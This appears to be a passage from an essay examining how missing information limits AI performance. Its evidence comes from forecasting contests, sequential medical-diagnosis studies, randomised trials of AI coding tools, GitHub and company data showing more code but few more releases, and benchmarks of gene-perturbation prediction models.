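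Alexander seems more likely to be right that there is substantial room for improvement, mainly because questions about policy and technology depend on many facts that no human forecaster has time to study. But Reeves is probably close to right about sport.

### Better reasoning or more information

An AI can win a forecasting contest by drawing better conclusions from the same facts or by finding more facts. ForecastBench isolates the effect of having more facts unusually well, because the same basic models answered the same questions with and without the market price. Seeing the price raised their index by a median of about 16 points.

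Wide reading also gives AI an advantage. A forecaster who writes the newsletter Telling the Future argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but changed position in August 2026 after working with the AI forecasting company Preseen. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopia's election board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. The system can do a week of the forecaster's research in half an hour. A person with unlimited time and a translator could find the same facts, so the advantage is mostly speed.

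Some companies also pay for information that their rivals lack. The British company Mantic gives its AI specialised datasets from behind paywalls, according to the Hindustan Times. But Jeffrey Liang won the September Metaculus Cup with a system that took him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars to build, beating four companies with more than $15 million in funding between them. Expensive data evidently isn't necessary to win, though one contest isn't enough to rule out that it helps.

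There is some evidence that the underlying model's quality matters too. In Metaculus's contests between AI systems up to mid-2025, the choice of model made the biggest difference, while no news-search service gave a consistent advantage over the others. But newer models reason better and know more, so these results don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Developers can also give an AI a snapshot of old data, ask it about events that have since happened, and repeat this with different instructions until its forecasts improve. People can't forget the outcome and try again, so they get much less practice from the same number of events.

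A direct test would give superforecasters and several AI models the same folder of documents, with no searching allowed and enough time to read everything. If AI still did better, the difference would come from reasoning and background knowledge. Adding documents to the folder would then show how much each kind of information improved the forecasts. The test would leave out people's ability to go and collect facts nobody has written down, which is an advantage they still have over AI.

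## Trials and field data on missing information in medicine, software and cell biology

Forecasting contests mostly test what an AI concludes from published facts. In many jobs, the facts that would settle a question are missing at the start. A doctor gets them by questioning and testing the patient. In a software project, they may exist only in the heads of the people who built it, the kind of local knowledge Hayek wrote about. In cell biology, often nobody has measured them yet.

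### Diagnosis one question at a time

Most tests of medical AI put the entire case into the prompt. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, starts each case with two or three sentences, and the AI can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. In one case, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around her tonsils, and drugs against infection haven't helped.

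A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the AI asks for it specifically. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the true one and accepts it if it would lead to largely the same treatment. Each visit to a doctor adds $300 to the AI's bill, and each test adds an American hospital's list price.

The 304 cases come from a series of difficult teaching cases in the New England Journal of Medicine. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second picks the tests that best tell them apart. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors.

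Microsoft published a larger version of the study in Science in October 2026, with 325 emergency cases from hospital records added. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the share of correct diagnoses:

| | MAI-DxO | General doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

These doctors could consult reference works. In the 2025 version, 21 doctors who were not allowed to look anything up got 20% right on 56 of the hard cases. Access to reference works may explain part of the difference between 20% and 36%, although the two groups also saw different sets of cases.

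In the 2025 version, doctors and AI questioned the same Gatekeeper, so both had access to the same facts. The AI won by asking for more useful facts, drawing better conclusions from them, or both. But UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that the study didn't include the specialists or whole teams who normally handle cases this hard. The doctors in the comparison were generalists working alone.

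### Choosing what to find out

Suppose eight diseases are equally likely, and a doctor tests for them one at a time. Finding the right one takes 4.4 tests on average. A test for a single disease gives 0.54 bits of information, while a question that splits the list in half, perhaps about recent travel, gives one bit. If suitable questions exist, three of them are always enough to identify the disease. The best question depends on the current probabilities, so a good investigator picks the next question after seeing each answer.

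Nori and colleagues describe a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, given only a simple prompt, settled early on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, running on the same model, considered poisons available inside a hospital and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and a test for toxic alcohols confirmed the diagnosis, bringing the total cost to $795.

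The 2025 results show the same effect across all 304 cases:

| Set-up, all using o3 | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper configuration | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Better choices cut the bill by more than two-thirds without any loss of accuracy, but they could not fully replace the facts. Nori and colleagues also restricted MAI-DxO in stages, down to a version that could ask questions but order no tests, and one that had to answer from the opening sentences alone. The language model stayed the same, so the differences between versions measure how much the extra facts helped. Accuracy fell as the budget shrank.

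Different models given the simple prompt showed a similar pattern. Those that ordered few tests got 30–50% right, and those that ordered many got 70–79%. This comparison probably overstates the value of testing, because the models that ordered more tests also tended to reason better. Nori and colleagues think the weaker models considered fewer diseases, so they never ordered the test that would have revealed the right one. If so, these models lacked some information because they reasoned poorly.

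Newer models already investigate well without the panel. UA.News reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt solved 78.9% of the hard cases in the 2026 study at about $8,400 each. The panel added about four percentage points and saved about $3,000. According to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*, the later GPT-5.5 solved only 72% with the short prompt but nearly 87% with the panel, so instructions on how to investigate can still make a large difference. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 got about 85% right with or without the panel.

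### What the simulated patients leave out

The AI often asked for a test that the real doctors had never done. At first the Gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but this hinted that the AI was on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues therefore had the Gatekeeper make up a result that fitted the rest of the case. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its replies found eight that might be a problem and none that gave away the diagnosis. But these made-up results are tidier than real ones, because real tests sometimes give false alarms and real patients may forget symptoms or describe them badly.

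The hard set consists of solved cases published in a journal. Somebody eventually found the deciding fact in each one, so the set leaves out patients whose illness nobody could explain. It also contains no healthy people, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who had none, which is a serious risk for a system that orders tests.

The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but they include only admitted patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians rechecked 71 of these records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. If uncorrected records contain errors at a similar rate, even a perfect diagnostician would be marked wrong on many of them, and the best possible score might not be far above GPT-5.5's 85%. Microsoft attributes the panel's small benefit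 on these cases to gains shrinking near the theoretical maximum.

### Diagnosis with real patients

*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI reasoning model on real emergency cases. They graded the model at three moments between the patient's arrival and admission to the hospital, and it matched and often outperformed doctors. On arrival, when the staff knew least, the model gave the right diagnosis or something very close in 67% of 76 cases, compared with 55% for doctors. But the model worked only from text that people had written after examining the patients.

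Between April and November 2025, Google's chatbot AMIE had to collect the facts itself, by text chat with 98 patients at a Boston clinic before they saw a doctor. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that the final diagnosis was first on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses for 56% of patients, in the top three for 75% and in the top seven for 90%. A doctor supervised every chat, and none had to be stopped for safety reasons. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the supervisors did note one invented statement and clarified medical points in five chats.

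AMIE couldn't examine patients or see their medical records. Even so, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) found that its lists of possible diagnoses and its treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors. The doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. Local knowledge probably helps with both, since a doctor knows what the clinic offers and may know the patient. But the study didn't compare AMIE's performance with and without the records, so we can't tell how much of the difference they would have removed.

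An AI system that can see the patient faces other difficulties. Google DeepMind tested a later system, its "AI co-clinician", in 120 simulated video visits with doctors playing the patients. The system could correct a patient's inhaler technique, but according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*, experienced doctors were still better at spotting critical warning signs and carrying out physical examinations.

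### Experienced programmers with and without AI

An AI can have access to an entire software project and still lack context. For example, the code may contain a step that looks useless but is needed for one customer's old equipment, and only the person who wrote it remembers why it is there.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial with people who had this kind of knowledge. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the design. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether a developer could use AI on each task. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now long out of date.

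In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison reports that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence of its actual effect.

METR suggested several likely causes, including unreliable AI output, the size of the projects, and knowledge that the developers had but the AI lacked. PJ Hagerty, who works on AI at IBM, told Davison that AI probably uses the resources a junior developer would, but "with none of the context". Missing context is a plausible explanation, but the trial randomised access to AI, not to context, so it can't separate the effect of missing knowledge from the effects of a weak model or of developers already being fast on projects they know well.

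METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and published the results in February 2026. A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI:

| | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

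Both later intervals include zero, and METR (2026) considers the estimates unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than estimated.

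*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for the effect of this selection in METR's data. AI reduced task time by about 6% across the whole sample and by about 12% on the tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. The developers' forecasts were evidently somewhat informative, which makes it more likely that the tasks they held back would have raised the average saving.

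If the returning developers really went from slower to faster within a year, unwritten context can't have been a fixed barrier. They presumably knew their projects as well as before and still hadn't written everything down, but their tools and their practice with them had changed. By late 2025 many were using agents such as Claude Code, which can recover some of the context themselves by searching a project's files and running its tests.

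### Much more code and slightly more software

Even when individual tasks take much less time, a company may finish little more work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers save their work in small bundles called commits, then submit a set of commits as a pull request, which somebody else reviews and merges into the project. The project periodically publishes a release, a finished version that people can install.

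The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Commits rose by 40% with the first, by 140% with the first two and by 180% with all three. The later stages grew much less:

| Measure of output | Level with all three kinds of tool, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
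| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which code has to combine with human work, such as review, before it becomes a product. In a simplified version with one stage, where both inputs start at 1 and matter equally, output is

Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

C is the amount of code and H the amount of human work. The exponents come from the paper's estimate that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.25, which means one is a poor substitute for the other. If C rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by 26%, and any further increase would require more human work.

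Amdahl's law, used earlier to calculate the speed-up of a research project with slow experiments, is the same formula with exponents of −1. Under that law, unlimited code would double output. The bottleneck in software therefore seems tighter than adding up the time spent on each stage would suggest, perhaps because more code also gives reviewers more work.

The study isn't a randomised trial, so developers might have adopted a new tool just when starting a large project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI and by confirming that adopters and their matches had followed similar trends. They matched each adopter with a similar developer from a year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. This was sensible, given that Daniotti, Wachs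 and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States.

### Whether context, review or demand holds releases back

Company records suggest that code review limits how much software gets finished. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who analysed 300 million work events at more than 700 companies from 2021 to March 2026. After companies introduced AI agents, they produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. But they didn't complete noticeably more of the tasks and features on their planning lists, and those tasks didn't become larger or more complex.

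The average time between submitting a pull request and merging it grew by 49%. The share of requests where reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled, and reviewers wrote 35% more comments on each request. Companies assigned 14% more of their employees to reviewing. By March 2026, 80% of companies also used AI for some reviews, but AI wrote only 23% of the comments.

Missing context could be part of the reason. Reviewers often check whether new code meets requirements that nobody wrote down, and an AI that doesn't know them will have more code sent back. But reviewers would also ask for more changes if the code had more bugs, or if developers submitted it without reading it. A count of rejected requests can't distinguish these causes. Someone would have to read the comments and count how many supplied a fact the AI couldn't have found.

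Weak demand can't explain why merging takes longer, because merging happens before customers see anything, but it may matter after release. Demirer and colleagues looked at Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of apps in the three months after release didn't increase in any. Either the additional apps are poor, or people need time to find them, and the data can't show which. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where finding customers isn't a problem.

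Review therefore has the strongest evidence as the bottleneck for releases, but the share due to missing context hasn't been measured. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers blamed human processes that hadn't changed, and Demirer added that some bottlenecks are technical tasks that people must do because AI isn't good at them. Companies can reorganise those processes, and better models may take over those tasks, so the bottleneck may not last.

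Anthropic, where AI does much of the work, shows less sign of a bottleneck. In a later investigation there, METR found that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and development. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check whether context or review was slowing anything down.

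### Predicting what a gene change does to a cell

An AI programmer can ask a colleague for a missing fact, but in cell biology there may be nobody who knows it. Biologists can turn a chosen gene up or down with CRISPR-based tools and measure how the activity of all the others changes. Human cells have about 20,000 genes, which form about 200 million pairs, far too many to test one by one. A model that predicted the results would remove the need for some of the experiments that Kelly and Amodei regard as limiting progress in biology.

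Several groups have trained large neural networks on measurements of millions of single cells to predict the effects of changing gene activity. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. The first task used data from an experiment in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single-gene changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the remaining pairs.

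The main rival was a sum. For a change to genes A and B together, it predicts

activity after A and B = activity after A + activity after B − normal activity

with activity on a logarithmic scale. If some other gene normally has an activity of 5, and A raises it to 6 and B to 7, the prediction is 8. This rule ignores the training data on pairs entirely, yet every deep model had a substantially larger error.

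The sum is wrong when two genes interact, for example when the true value is 7 because B's effect makes A's redundant. Biologists most want a model to predict these interactions, but only about 4% of the measurements showed a clear one. No deep model found them better than a rule that always predicts no change from a normal cell. Several of the models gave nearly the same prediction whichever gene the researchers had changed.

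The second task was to predict the effect of changing a gene that had not been changed in the training data. None of the deep models consistently beat a simple linear model, or a prediction that used the average result of all the other changes.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, which makes misuse of the software less likely. But they used only four datasets, all from what they describe as cancer cell lines. Such cells carry many mutations, and the developers of one model had deliberately left these cells out of its training data.

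### Better data or better models

The same paper contains a useful experiment on the value of different information. The linear model describes each gene by a short list of numbers and learns how the numbers for the changed gene affect those for the measured ones. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues kept this simple model and replaced the lists:

| Where the description of the genes came from | Result on unseen gene changes |
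|---|---|
| The training data for the task | Deep models could not consistently beat it |
| Two large models trained on undisturbed cells | Better than the average, but not consistently better than the row above |
| Gene-change experiments in a different line of cells | Consistently better than every other method |

They also put the descriptions that two of the deep models had learned into the linear model, which then predicted at least as well as those models did with their own much larger networks. The right kind of data measurably improved predictions on this task, but the larger networks did not.

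Measurements of millions of undisturbed cells show which genes are active together. As with the two lights, finding out which genes drive the others generally takes an intervention, such as changing a gene. A better model might still learn more from the undisturbed cells than these models did.

Later work hasn't clearly reversed the finding. *Systema* compared three of the same models with simple averages on ten datasets and found that the models and the averages performed about equally well. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (July 2026) tested four datasets and found what its title states, but its task was different. The models already had data on how some groups of cells responded to a stimulus and had to predict how a new group would respond.

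The results of such tests depend on which baselines are used. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* compared a newer model with several learned methods and with a rule that predicts no change. That rule is easier to beat than the average, because the average has the smallest squared error of any fixed guess on the data it comes from. The results also depend on the score. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, notes that several recent benchmarks use measures on which the large models do better, and describes the question as open. A drug company looking for the few genes with the strongest effect may need a different score from a biologist who wants the whole profile.

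So far, the clearest improvement has come from more relevant experiments rather than larger models. But the results of those experiments carried over only partly from one cell line to the other, and predictions were more accurate for genes that behaved similarly in both. A laboratory studying an unfamiliar kind of cell would therefore still have to run some experiments on it.
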